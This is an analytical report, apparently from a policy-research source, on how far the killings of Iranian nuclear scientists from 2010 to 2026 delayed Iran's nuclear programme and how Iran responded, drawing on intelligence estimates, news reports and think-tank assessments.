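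One reason few scientists defect is fear of punishment, as the case of Shahram Amiri illustrates. Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. American officials said he had come willingly, but in one of several contradictory videos he said that agents had abducted him. He went home to his family in 2010, and in 2016 Iran hanged him for passing secrets to the United States, which other Iranian scientists almost certainly saw as a warning.

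Defection worked far better in Taiwan. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of the institute where Taiwan was secretly working towards nuclear weapons, had been an informant for the CIA. He left for the United States with his family in January 1988. The American government then pressed Taiwan into ending the programme and shutting down the research reactor involved.

Taiwan stopped its nuclear programme because of American pressure, not because it could not replace Chang's skills. His information helped the United States confront the Taiwanese government, which depended on American protection and could not easily refuse. Iran does not depend on the United States in this way, so an Iranian defector would be useful mainly as a source of intelligence. That intelligence can still be valuable, and an attacker who kills a scientist loses any chance of learning what he knows.

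### Jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced unpaid wages or unemployment. American officials feared that some would sell their skills to other governments or to terrorist groups. The United States responded with the Nunn–Lugar programme, which secured and dismantled Soviet weapons, and with related schemes that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1992, was partly meant to give them lasting peaceful work. Agahi explains that the purpose was to remove the financial pressure on scientists to sell what they knew, and that nobody expected them to forget it.

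A 2005 study by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber offers some evidence that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in those countries. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. However, the survey measured what people said they might do, which is a weak guide to what they would have done if offered a job. Scientists who already preferred to work with the West may also have been more likely to apply for grants.

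A 2007 GAO audit of a similar programme, run by the US Department of Energy, was less encouraging. It found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, so much of the money was going to people who posed little risk. These findings do not apply directly to the International Science and Technology Center, but any such programme has to identify the right people, just as a campaign of killing does.

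Some expertise may have reached Iran anyway. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) describes the case of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute. The IAEA reported that a foreign expert had given Iran important help, and other sources identified him as Danilenko, who denied helping Iran's nuclear programme. He left the institute in 1989, before the Soviet collapse and the Western job schemes. If the allegation is true, it shows that a programme aimed at current staff can miss people who have already left, but not that the schemes failed for the scientists they reached.

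No large movement of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states has come to light, but nobody knows how many would have gone without the grants. The schemes also depended on Russia and the other former Soviet states, which let foreigners fund their institutes and meet their scientists. The United States set up a smaller scheme for Iraqi weapons scientists while it occupied the country after the 2003 invasion. A similar offer in Iran would need the consent of the Iranian government, which still employs most of the experts and has executed one who returned from the United States.

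## How far did the killings set Iran back?

No public evidence shows that the killings of 2010 to 2020 delayed an Iranian bomb. The killings during the twelve-day war of June 2025 probably lengthened the time Iran would need for weaponization. But Israel also bombed laboratories, plants and records during that war, and no published estimate convincingly separates the two effects.

### How to estimate a delay

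A scientist's death usually delays a programme by less than the time it takes to replace him. Most tasks in a large project can slip a little without holding up the rest, and the time a task can slip is called its slack. If replacing the scientist takes longer than the slack in his work, his death delays the programme by the difference, and otherwise it causes no delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme takes 4 months to recruit a dead expert's successor, who then needs 8 months to learn the written material, 9 to acquire the expert's practical skills and 3 to fit into the team. Replacing the expert therefore takes 24 months. The programme finishes 18 months late if the task had 6 months of slack, and on time if it had 24 months or more.

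Small changes in the assumptions greatly alter the result. A deputy who already knows the papers can start with the 9 months of practice, which cuts the replacement time to 12 months and the delay to 6. Fear among possible recruits would lengthen the first stage, while capable AI might shorten the second. When several experts on separate tasks die together, the delays overlap, so the total delay depends on the successor who takes longest to train. But each successor may take longer to train if the dead experts would have taught one another's replacements.

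The setback is harder to calculate for a programme that has not been ordered to build a bomb, because there is no completion date to delay. According to US intelligence, Iran's programme was in that position throughout the period of the killings. Such a programme has time to find successors and let them read, but they cannot get much practice at work that nobody is doing. In the example, the first 12 months of replacement could pass without delaying a bomb, but the other 12 would still remain when the order came. For Iran, then, a setback means extra time between deciding to build a weapon and finishing one.

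Many published estimates of Iran's nuclear setback measure something other than the effect of the killings. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, written two weeks after the American strikes of June 2025, distinguishes the time Iran would need to rebuild its whole programme from the shorter time it would need to make a first weapon. The second is shorter because a state can make one bomb without restoring all the plants it used to run. Officials and critics may therefore not disagree when they give different figures, since one group may be citing the first time and the other the second.

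### The killings of 2010 to 2012

The attacks of 2010 to 2012 had no visible effect on enrichment. According to IAEA inspection reports, Iran had produced a total of about two tonnes of low-enriched uranium by late January 2010, just after the first killing, and about five and a half tonnes by early February 2012, weeks after the fourth. (Both figures are weights of the uranium compound that centrifuges process.) During those two years Iran also began enriching some uranium to a higher level and opened a second enrichment plant, at Fordow.

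These totals cannot show how fast enrichment would have grown if the four men had lived. Sabotage was also affecting the plants. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, the computer virus Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel developed together, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in the early 2010s. Production rose despite that damage, so the effect of losing one plant supervisor would probably not be visible in the totals.

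The figures are even less useful for measuring the effect on weaponization. Only Ahmadi Roshan had a well-documented job in enrichment, and weapons work of the kind linked to Alimohammadi and Shahriari produces no material for inspectors to weigh. In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA reported no credible sign of weapons-related activity after 2009, the year before the first of these killings. If that is correct, the dead men's tasks could have waited almost indefinitely in 2010, and their deaths reduced Iran's reserve of skill without delaying any current project.

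Shlomo Brom and Shimon Stein, two Israeli analysts, reached a similar conclusion in *Does the Cost of the Fakhrizadeh Assassination Outweigh the Benefits?*, which they wrote in December 2020 for INSS, a research institute at Tel Aviv University. They found no evidence that the earlier campaign had meaningfully delayed the programme or deterred scientists from taking part. They thought the programme was already too large and mature for a few killings to matter, and that sanctions, cyber operations, the exposure of secret sites and the 2015 deal had all slowed it far more.

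The programme is secret, so an absence of evidence is weak proof, but analysts with very different politics agree on this point. The Institute for Science and International Security makes the most detailed case that the killings of 2025 did serious harm, yet it describes the losses before that year as disruptive in the short term and manageable in the long term.

Israeli officials have claimed a larger effect. Zarka, the ambassador to France, said in June 2025 that Iran "would have had a bomb a long time ago" without the repeated setbacks to its programme. His claim covers sabotage as well as killings, and he assumes that Iran was trying to build a bomb throughout, which US intelligence did not believe.

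### The loss of Fakhrizadeh

More people expected Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020 to matter. The Economist's *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme is assassinated* called him probably the most important single store of Iran's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Israel Hayom (2021) described him as irreplaceable because he had both knowledge and power. Eric Brewer, a former counter-proliferation director at the US National Security Council, was more cautious, telling The Economist that the killing might temporarily disrupt whatever projects Fakhrizadeh had been working on.

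Norman Roule, who coordinated American intelligence on Iran from 2008 to 2017, gave the best reason for expecting a large loss. He pointed out that Fakhrizadeh was the only senior Iranian official who had ever managed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Fakhrizadeh handled its budgets and staff, fought off bureaucratic rivals, and reportedly had rare access to the supreme leader. Roule doubted that any successor would have the same standing. A supreme leader who badly wanted a bomb could immediately give a new manager access and money, but the manager would still lack Fakhrizadeh's experience.

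Roule also suggested that Iran might have had no other copy of the archive that Israel took in 2018. In that case, only people like Fakhrizadeh would have known which methods had failed. But the Institute for Science and International Security later reported that Israel had destroyed a copy in Tehran in June 2025. If that report is right, Iran had a copy for at least four years after Fakhrizadeh's death, and his successors could have used it.

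The most dramatic numbers came from a British newspaper, The Jewish Chronicle, in February 2021. Its unnamed sources said Israeli analysts had raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb from about three and a half months to two years. The paper also reported that senior Mossad figures privately thought it was closer to five years, and that Iran expected to wait six years before a replacement was fully effective. Roule's analysis appeared alongside the article.

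Within days, The Jerusalem Post disputed the longest figures. It had learned that the Mossad's leaders thought Iran would need two years at most to build a bomb and considered the six-year claim wrong. It added that American and European officials who wanted to revive the nuclear deal had a reason to make the danger look distant, while the Mossad's leaders wanted to keep some sense of urgency.

Even the reported rise from three and a half months to two years probably owes little to Fakhrizadeh's death, because the two figures seem to measure different things. The lower one is close to late 2020 estimates of how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Two years was an Israeli estimate for the weapon itself. Tamir Hayman, Israel's head of military intelligence, was using that estimate in February 2021. When he retired that October, he still gave about two years, counted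 from a decision to go ahead. Binnie's *Israeli military intelligence chief says Iran still two years from nuclear weapon* reports that Hayman saw great progress in enrichment but none in other areas, and no order from the supreme leader to proceed. He did not connect the lack of progress with Fakhrizadeh.

American estimates allow a fairer comparison. Officials estimated in 2015, before Fakhrizadeh's death, and again in April 2022, after it, that weaponization would take Iran about a year. These estimates are too rough to rule out a delay of some months, and the figure might have fallen if he had lived, but they are hard to reconcile with a setback of several years.

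US intelligence assessments support the same conclusion. In April 2021 the agencies judged that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a nuclear device, according to the text reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Intelligence Annual Threat Assessment 2021* (2021). They had said much the same for years before Fakhrizadeh was killed, so his death cannot explain why the work was not under way.

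By July 2024 the American intelligence agencies were more worried. ODNI (2024), a report by the office that oversees them, found that since 2020 Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device". The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* noted that the report also dropped the earlier statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device. But an American official said the agencies still did not think Iran was building a weapon. Much of their concern was about the rise in enrichment after 2020, which did not depend on Fakhrizadeh's field.

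Israel's own account also weakens the case for a long setback. In June 2025, Netanyahu said that Iranian scientists were leading a race to build atomic weapons. If he was right, the programme was moving fast only four and a half years after losing its founder. If US intelligence was right that there was no race, Iran had ample time to train replacements before it needed them.

### The case for a setback of years in June 2025

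The attacks of June 2025 killed many more people and gave the programme no time to adjust between deaths. Zarka said in *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press article published by Arab News, that the dead men "basically had everything in their mind". He claimed that losing the whole group had set the programme back "by quite a number of years", and that Iran would find it almost impossible to make a weapon from the surviving material and equipment. His is one of very few public estimates of the delay caused by the deaths alone.

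Effie Defrin, the Israeli military's spokesman, made a similar claim a week later. According to Lappin's *Israel believes Iranian nuclear program was set back by years*, he said that Israel had killed Iran's top tier of scientists, most of them over 60, and that nobody could replace them. He expected Iran to need years to rebuild that capacity. Both men were defending an operation their government had just carried out, and neither explained the basis for the estimate.

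The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the programme lost its most experienced specialists, as well as managers, who are hard to find. Two of the eleven men on the Israeli list had links to buying equipment abroad, a skill that a country under sanctions needs. Because so few people understood the secret work as a whole, the institute expects any successors to have less information and face greater danger.

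But the institute does not estimate the delay in years. Its president, David Albright, told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the overall delay was "hard to quantify". In a May 2026 Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, he said the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that would work as intended. This damage is different from a delay, because Iran might assemble a weapon on schedule and still not trust it, much as the young physicists at Livermore could not be sure of their design until a veteran confirmed it.

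Some Iranian statements support part of the Israeli case. After five professors at Shahid Beheshti University died, its president said the loss had "created a gap" that would take time to close, though he added that others could fill their places. His admission is more credible than the boast of another Iranian official, who said that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. However, the president was speaking about a university, and a nuclear engineering department can restore its teaching long before anyone regains a secret skill.

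Many of the scientists were about 60 and had decades of experience. Nine of the eleven had worked on the Amad Plan, which younger colleagues could not have done. But many would soon have retired, and any competent manager would already have been preparing successors. If a specialist had five working years left, the programme lost at most that much of his work when he was killed, unless he had put off teaching what he knew.

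Defrin's claim that nobody could replace them is also hard to reconcile with other Israeli statements. The officer who helped plan the killings said his team had mapped about 100 scientists, so the eleven men on Israel's list would be roughly a ninth of that group. In 2021 Jacob Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, put the number of Iranians who understood weaponization in "double digits". The two groups may not be identical. Israel chose the men it considered most valuable, so the survivors must have been less experienced on average, but there were still enough of them to teach others.

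### Successors and surviving records

Independent analysts mostly expected Iran to recover, though they thought the deaths would do some harm to its nuclear programme. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, told the Associated Press that blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students would be able to work out the rest. He described the likely replacements as "in maybe the next league down". He thought they would eventually succeed, but that killing scientists as well as bombing buildings would delay them longer than either would alone.

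Fitzpatrick's argument depends on whether records and trained people survived, and the evidence that they did is fairly good. Iran had apparently duplicated at least some of its records, and most of the men on the Israeli list had worked at universities. Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani had each supervised a large number of theses. A student can learn the physics and the methods by writing a thesis on a related subject, but gets no practice in a weapons project. Some of the teachers' experience would therefore have been lost when they died, however many students they had.

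Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in October 2026, also accepts that killing experts may slow technical work for a time. But she argues that the scientific system that produced them survives, as does the knowledge they had already passed on. CSIS likewise expects Iran to replace its lost scientists over time. It adds that the survivors may be afraid to work openly, and that Iran's government will struggle to recruit for a secret project because Israeli intelligence has penetrated it so deeply. Those effects would lengthen the recruiting stage, but no public data show how many people have refused such work.

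Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based expert on nuclear arsenals, is more sceptical that the specialists matter much. He told the Associated Press that fissile material is the key element and that "the rest is reasonably well-known". He thinks weaponization could be delayed considerably without delaying the bomb, because a state spends most of its time obtaining the material.

American estimates from before the war suggest the opposite. By 2022, officials expected weaponization to take far longer than producing the material. On those figures, the weapons specialists had almost no slack, so a delay to their work should have delayed a bomb by nearly as much. That made it close to the best time for killings to have an effect. Israel then bombed the enrichment plants, which made the material much slower to produce and gave the specialists' work more slack.

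### Deaths and bombing together

The invented example shows why the delays from a death and a bombing cannot simply be added together. The specialist's death alone delayed that programme by 18 months, because replacing him took 24 months and his task had 6 months of slack. Suppose that the programme would finish when its fissile material was ready, and that bombing delayed the material by 12 months. The specialist's task would then have 18 months of slack, so his death would add only 6 months to the 12, making the total delay 18 months rather than 30. An analyst could attribute all 18 months to the death, or 12 to the bombing and 6 to the death, and either would be consistent with the figures.

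Bombing can also make a scientist's death harder to recover from. Successors need laboratories and test equipment to practise with, and Israel damaged many of the places where they could have trained. The Jerusalem Post reported that senior Israeli officers, considering both kinds of loss, thought it nearly impossible for Iran to complete all the work a weapon requires in less than a couple of years. They thought it might take longer, since Iran would have to restore many processes at once with fewer scientists than had first developed them over many years.

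For enrichment, the effects of the killings and the bombing can be roughly separated. Bombs destroyed or badly damaged the known plants, and only two of the eleven men on Israel's list had done even theoretical work on centrifuges, so nearly all of that setback comes from the bombing. The effects are harder to separate for weaponization, because within days Israel killed the specialists, hit the buildings where some of them worked and reportedly destroyed records. Satellite images can show damage to the buildings, but not whether the surviving engineers know how to do the work of those who were killed.

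The official estimates do not help much, because they describe different things. PBS News' *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back* reports the lowest estimate, an early finding by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* compares the Israel Atomic Energy Commission's estimate with the Pentagon's. CSIS gives the view of James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, two independent arms control experts.

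| Date | Who gave the estimate | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | Setback from the American strikes |
| June 2025 | Joshua Zarka | "Quite a number of years" | Setback from the scientists' deaths |
| June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback from the American and Israeli strikes |
| June 2025 | Effie Defrin | More than two years | Time to rebuild the programme |
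| July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years | Setback from the strikes |
| July 2025 | James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis | About a year | Time to a first weapon |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Nine months to a year | Time to a first weapon |

Some of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates may come from how officials presented them. ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials privately estimated a delay of only two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission spoke of many years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the remaining differences between the two allies to their military doctrines, risk tolerance and starting assumptions.

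The American figure of May 2026 is the most useful because it can be compared with an earlier one. Before the June 2025 war, US intelligence believed Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build one in about three to six months. Afterwards it estimated nine months to a year. The estimate therefore rose by about six months after both the killings and the bombing, which is far less than Zarka claimed for the killings alone.

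The true setback may be larger. The Miami Herald story lists the killings among the reasons Iran might be further behind than estimated, so the analysts may not have fully accounted for them. The sources also said that individual agencies sometimes disagree with the consensus. And the estimate may refer to a simple device, which would require fewer of the dead scientists' skills than a warhead small enough for a missile.

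The deaths of SPND's leaders in 2026 did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, which in May was still nine months to a year. The sources said this was mainly because the new campaign had concentrated on conventional forces. A three-month range could hide a small delay, but the estimate should have risen if American analysts had thought that losing SPND's leaders would delay a bomb by years.

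### Assessments from July to November 2026

The latest assessments, several by Israelis with long careers in security, describe Iran's expertise as damaged but still present. On 27 July Avner Vilan, a former senior security official, told a conference in Israel that the strikes had damaged the main enrichment sites and parts of the infrastructure for developing weapons, but that Iran still had highly enriched uranium, some centrifuges and the technical expertise to continue. ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) took its title from his remark that destroying any one part would not make the programme disappear.

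At the same event Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, warned that Iran could reach "nuclear weapons capability" within weeks if it kept its uranium and kept running advanced centrifuges. She probably meant material for a weapon, since even the shorter American estimates for a finished bomb are in months. Her warning also depends on working centrifuges. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 attack (Arab News, *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*).

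In August Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there", according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). ynet's Hebrew report of the same day quoted experts warning that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. That is close to the American estimate from May, so these experts evidently did not think the deaths would prevent Iran from building a bomb for long.

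Iran maintains that force cannot remove the knowledge held in its institutions. *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), a September commentary from the state broadcaster Press TV, makes that case for the nuclear industry as a whole, in which a large workforce shares the knowledge. Iran denies having weapons specialists, so it has never said publicly how well that much smaller group has survived.

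The most recent detailed judgement comes from Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission and also worked for the IAEA. In November, the Israeli journalist Shimon Cohen quoted him in *The threat from Isfahan* (2026) as saying that Iran has "all the personnel required and all the knowledge" to rebuild. Asculai thinks the strikes and earlier operations delayed Iran substantially, but he is not certain that the military damage will add more than another two or three years to the delay.

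Asculai's view is credible because he does not play down the Iranian threat and has no obvious wish to belittle the Israeli strikes. However, he was talking mainly about Isfahan and uranium handling, where Iran has always had many trained people. Most assessments from this period have the same limitation. They are good evidence that the killings did not cripple the programme as a whole, but weaker evidence about the few weaponization specialists.

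Any delay the deaths caused also shrinks as time passes. In the invented example, a programme that began looking for a successor in June 2025 would have him ready in June 2027. If replacing the real scientists takes about that long, Iran could already be most of the way through the process, provided it has found people willing to do the work and somewhere for them to practise.

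## How did Iran respond to the killings?

After Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, demanded "definitive punishment" for those responsible, and President Hassan Rouhani promised a response "in due course". Within a week of the killing, parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to a much higher level and, unless sanctions ended, to restrict inspections.

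After the larger attacks of June 2025, Iran hid many of its surviving scientists and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. By late 2026 its politicians were openly debating whether to leave the treaty that forbids it from acquiring nuclear weapons. The killings contributed to these responses, but sanctions, sabotage and bombing often contributed more.

### The law of December 2020

Iran had been enriching uranium to about 4.5 per cent since July 2019, slightly above the 2015 deal's limit of 3.67 per cent, according to USIP's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. Under the new law, the AEOI had to start enriching to 20 per cent immediately and begin running at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges within three months. If the other parties to the deal did not free Iran's banking and oil sales from sanctions within two months, the government also had to end all inspections beyond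 those in its basic agreement with the IAEA. Officials who refused to comply faced criminal penalties, according to NIAC's translation of the full text, *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*.

The law was already before parliament as a bill when Fakhrizadeh was killed, although Fassihi and Sanger (2020) reported in *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors* that Iran passed it in response to the killing. According to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*, members had introduced the bill in early November, on the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the American embassy. They gave it "single-urgency" status, which meant that parliament should have considered it within two weeks, but it had still not passed when Fakhrizadeh was killed about three weeks later.

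The killing then sped up the bill's passage. Parliament raised the bill to "double-urgency", and two days after Fakhrizadeh's death 232 of the 246 members present voted for it, Tasnim News Agency's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) reported. Three days after that vote, the Guardian Council, a body of jurists that can veto legislation, approved a modified version.

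Rouhani opposed the law because he thought it would harm efforts to lift sanctions. The day after the killing he warned Iranians not to "take the bait" by overreacting, according to Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff*. His government argued that the Supreme National Security Council, not parliament, should decide nuclear policy. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived an attack in 2010 and now chaired parliament's nuclear committee, was among the members who told the government not to interfere. Rouhani refused to sign the law, so the speaker of parliament ordered its publication, according to Yeni Safak's *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran* (2020).

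The law does not mention Fakhrizadeh, and all its conditions concern sanctions. Iran gave a similar explanation in a note to the IAEA, which the agency published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). In it, Iran named the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the return of sanctions as the root causes, and the killing and recent sabotage at Natanz as further provocations. Iran had reason to emphasize sanctions, because Joe Biden had just taken office and a law about sanctions, unlike one about revenge, gave him something to negotiate over.

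The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* gives the most convincing judgement, that the killing "likely accelerated" the law. Many members of parliament had opposed the nuclear deal for years and would probably have kept pressing for such a law anyway. But Rouhani's government had been moving cautiously. Iran's production of enriched uranium had slowed that autumn, and the association thought Iran was avoiding steps that could make it harder for the United States to rejoin the deal. Without the killing, Rouhani might have been able to weaken the bill or delay it until Biden took office.

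The government carried out the law's main provisions. It resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and ended the additional inspections in February. Some observers had doubted that the law would matter. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s New Nuclear Law* called it as much theatre as reality, because parliament has a fairly small role in foreign policy.

### The move to 60 per cent

Sabotage was the immediate cause of the next increase in enrichment. On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far above any level it had reached before. It started within days and was still enriching to that level when the June 2025 war began.

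The law passed after Fakhrizadeh's death also required the AEOI to meet any peaceful demand for uranium enriched above 20 per cent, which made the move to 60 per cent easier. The killing therefore contributed to that move, but only indirectly. Agahi cites the events of 2020 as evidence that killing a scientist can be followed by an expansion of the programme. The expansion did follow the killing, but it may have had other causes as well.

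Fakhrizadeh was important for his work on weaponization, but Iran responded to his killing by speeding up enrichment. In late 2020 the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran would need three to four months to make enough material for one weapon. By March 2022 an American official put the time at as little as one week. If the killing contributed even slightly to that change, it helped Iran produce material for a bomb faster while disrupting its work on weaponization, which matters when judging whether the killing was worthwhile for Israel.

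### Hiding the survivors

Iran was already guarding some of its scientists in 2010. The most detailed account of what changed after June 2025 is an August 2025 report in The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which Ynetnews' *‘Dead men walking’* summarises. A senior Iranian official told the paper that several security agencies now protected the scientists together, whereas a single unit of the Revolutionary Guards had done so before. Officials asked each scientist whether he still trusted his bodyguards. Some said no, and Iran gave them new ones.

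Most of the survivors had also left their homes and university posts, according to the same report. Iran had moved them and their families to safe houses in Tehran or to villas on the northern coast. People with no connection to the nuclear programme had taken over their teaching.

These arrangements depend heavily on secrecy, and Israel had already found scientists in similar places during the war, including Seddighi Saber, who had taken refuge in a province on the same coast. Moving may still have protected many others. But Israel may have chosen not to attack some of them, so the number who survived does not reliably show how well the protection worked.

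The report relies largely on an anonymous official, and Ynetnews puts the number of researchers killed in the war at more than 30, well above any total that published names support. The account of the relocation is more plausible than that figure, because attacks on scientists in their own beds gave Iran an obvious reason to move the surviving scientists.

Iran also looked for informers. In early August 2025 it hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist accused of passing information to Israel and helping it kill his colleagues. The killings show that Israel had very good information about where scientists lived, so Iran had good reason to suspect that insiders were helping. But Vadi's conviction is weak evidence that he was one of them, because earlier cases in Iran's courts involved false confessions.

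His execution may discourage people from working for Israel, but also from working on secret projects. A young physicist who accepts such a job has to fear an Israeli attack and, if a colleague dies, the suspicion of his own government.

### Finding and training successors

Iran had spread its nuclear expertise widely before the war. According to Al Majalla, Abbasi-Davani said in April 2025, two months before his death, that the country's nuclear knowledge extended beyond the AEOI and its sites, because universities across Iran taught and researched the subject. That spread protects general nuclear knowledge better than it protects specialised experience in weapons work.

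Some evidence suggests that Iran had also prepared successors for that work. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that Iran had veterans of the Amad Plan "train a cadre of younger scientists", according to Carnegie's *Proliferation News*. If she is right, the most important training took place before June 2025, while the veterans were still alive and could teach openly at universities.

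Hiding the surviving experts protects them, but it makes training successors harder and probably slower. A professor in a villa on the coast cannot supervise a laboratory, spot promising students or pass on tacit knowledge by working beside a beginner every day. Iran could bring a few trusted students to him, but each visitor increases the risk that someone will reveal where he is.

Israeli experts told The Telegraph that a new generation had already replaced the dead scientists. Israel also believed that some surviving scientists were working at SPND. If both claims are true, the programme still has staff despite the threats. But the claims are convenient for Israel because they can justify more attacks. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence, told the paper that Israel would kill or threaten any scientist who dealt with the nuclear issue.

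These statements do not show how many people Iran has approached, or how many have refused. University enrolment would be a poor substitute, since a student of nuclear engineering may want to work in a hospital or a power station. Emigration figures would be hard to interpret because an engineer who leaves Iran may be escaping sanctions, unemployment or war. Researchers could separate fear of assassination from these motives only by asking people who had been offered secret work, which Iran is very unlikely to allow.

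### Looking for expertise in Russia

A programme that loses experts can also look for help abroad. Two Financial Times journalists uncovered the best-documented recent case, a pair of visits to Russia in 2024. In *The Covert Trip by Iranian Nuclear Experts to Russia*, Johnson and Seddon (2025) described a group of five who flew to Moscow that August. Their leader, Ali Kalvand, was a 43-year-old nuclear scientist who ran a small consulting firm called DamavandTec. He presented the other four as his employees.

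Johnson and Seddon found that this was a cover story. The men travelled on diplomatic service passports, some issued on the same day with consecutive numbers. Western officials said that one was a nuclear scientist who worked for SPND and another was a military counter-intelligence officer. A third had run a company that the United States had sanctioned for buying goods for SPND. The group visited Russian institutes that make dual-use technologies, which have civilian purposes but can also be relevant to weapons research.

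In November 2024 Kalvand took a second group to a laser company in St Petersburg licensed to do weapons work for Russia's defence ministry, according to Johnson and Seddon's *Iranian Nuclear Experts Held Second Covert Meeting With Russian Weapons Institute* (2025). His four companions were researchers with ties to Shahid Beheshti University, Islamic Azad University and Malek Ashtar University of Technology. One of the company's researchers visited Tehran the following February.

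Seven of the eleven men on Israel's list had held posts at those three universities. The visits therefore give some support to Grajewski's claim that other scientists from the same institutions were ready to continue the work, but do not show that they could do what the dead men had done.

Experts disagree about how much Russia helped. In remarks reported by Israel National News, Grajewski called the meetings "strong evidence that Russia was assisting Iran in its nuclear weapons-related research". Johnson and Seddon were more cautious, writing that the visits showed Russia was apparently willing to engage with Iran on such matters, but that the full extent of the cooperation was unknown. They also said that the first trip did not in itself give Western governments a reason to change their assessments of Iran's programme. Their view fits the published evidence better, because meetings are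 easier to document than what people learned at them. Russia says it opposes an Iranian nuclear weapon.

The visits took place in 2024, months before the killings of June 2025, so they cannot have been a response to them. They came almost four years after Fakhrizadeh's death, and no published report links them to it. Iran had reportedly received important foreign help long before anyone attacked its scientists. Al Majalla predicts that killing Iran's experts will push the country further towards Russia or North Korea. This is reasonable, but the 2024 visits are not evidence for it. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Kalvand and DamavandTec, which may make this route harder to use.

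### Inspections since June 2025

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. It has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not provided up-to-date reports on its nuclear material. In June 2026 the agency's board urged Iran to account for its most highly enriched uranium but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

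The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and since both can veto the Council's actions, the referral is unlikely to have much practical effect. Later that month, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News that Iran would accept inspections as part of a diplomatic agreement.

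Iran mainly blames the disruption of inspections on the bombing and the threat of more. In September its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". In November he said holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to "blaming the victim rather than the aggressor", according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

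Abbasi-Davani expressed distrust of the agency in 2011, and the killings probably add to that distrust. But Iran would have had strong reasons to keep inspectors away from its bombed plants even if Israel had not killed any scientists. Keeping them out would let it hide how much uranium had survived and offer access in return for concessions.

The loss of inspections also makes it harder to judge whether the killings worked. Inspectors can track declared material and equipment, and in the past they asked Iran about its scientists and their work. Without regular access, outsiders depend more on satellite images and intelligence, and it is hard to tell from either whether a new team is becoming competent.

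### The debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice. Leaving would remove Iran's main legal obligation not to build a bomb, but it would not mean that Iran had decided to build one.

Seddighi Saber's brother linked the killings to this debate most directly. In the summer of 2025, he called on Iran to leave the treaty and said it could have built nuclear weapons within two years if it had wanted them. His demand is understandable given how many relatives he had lost, but he did not speak for the government.

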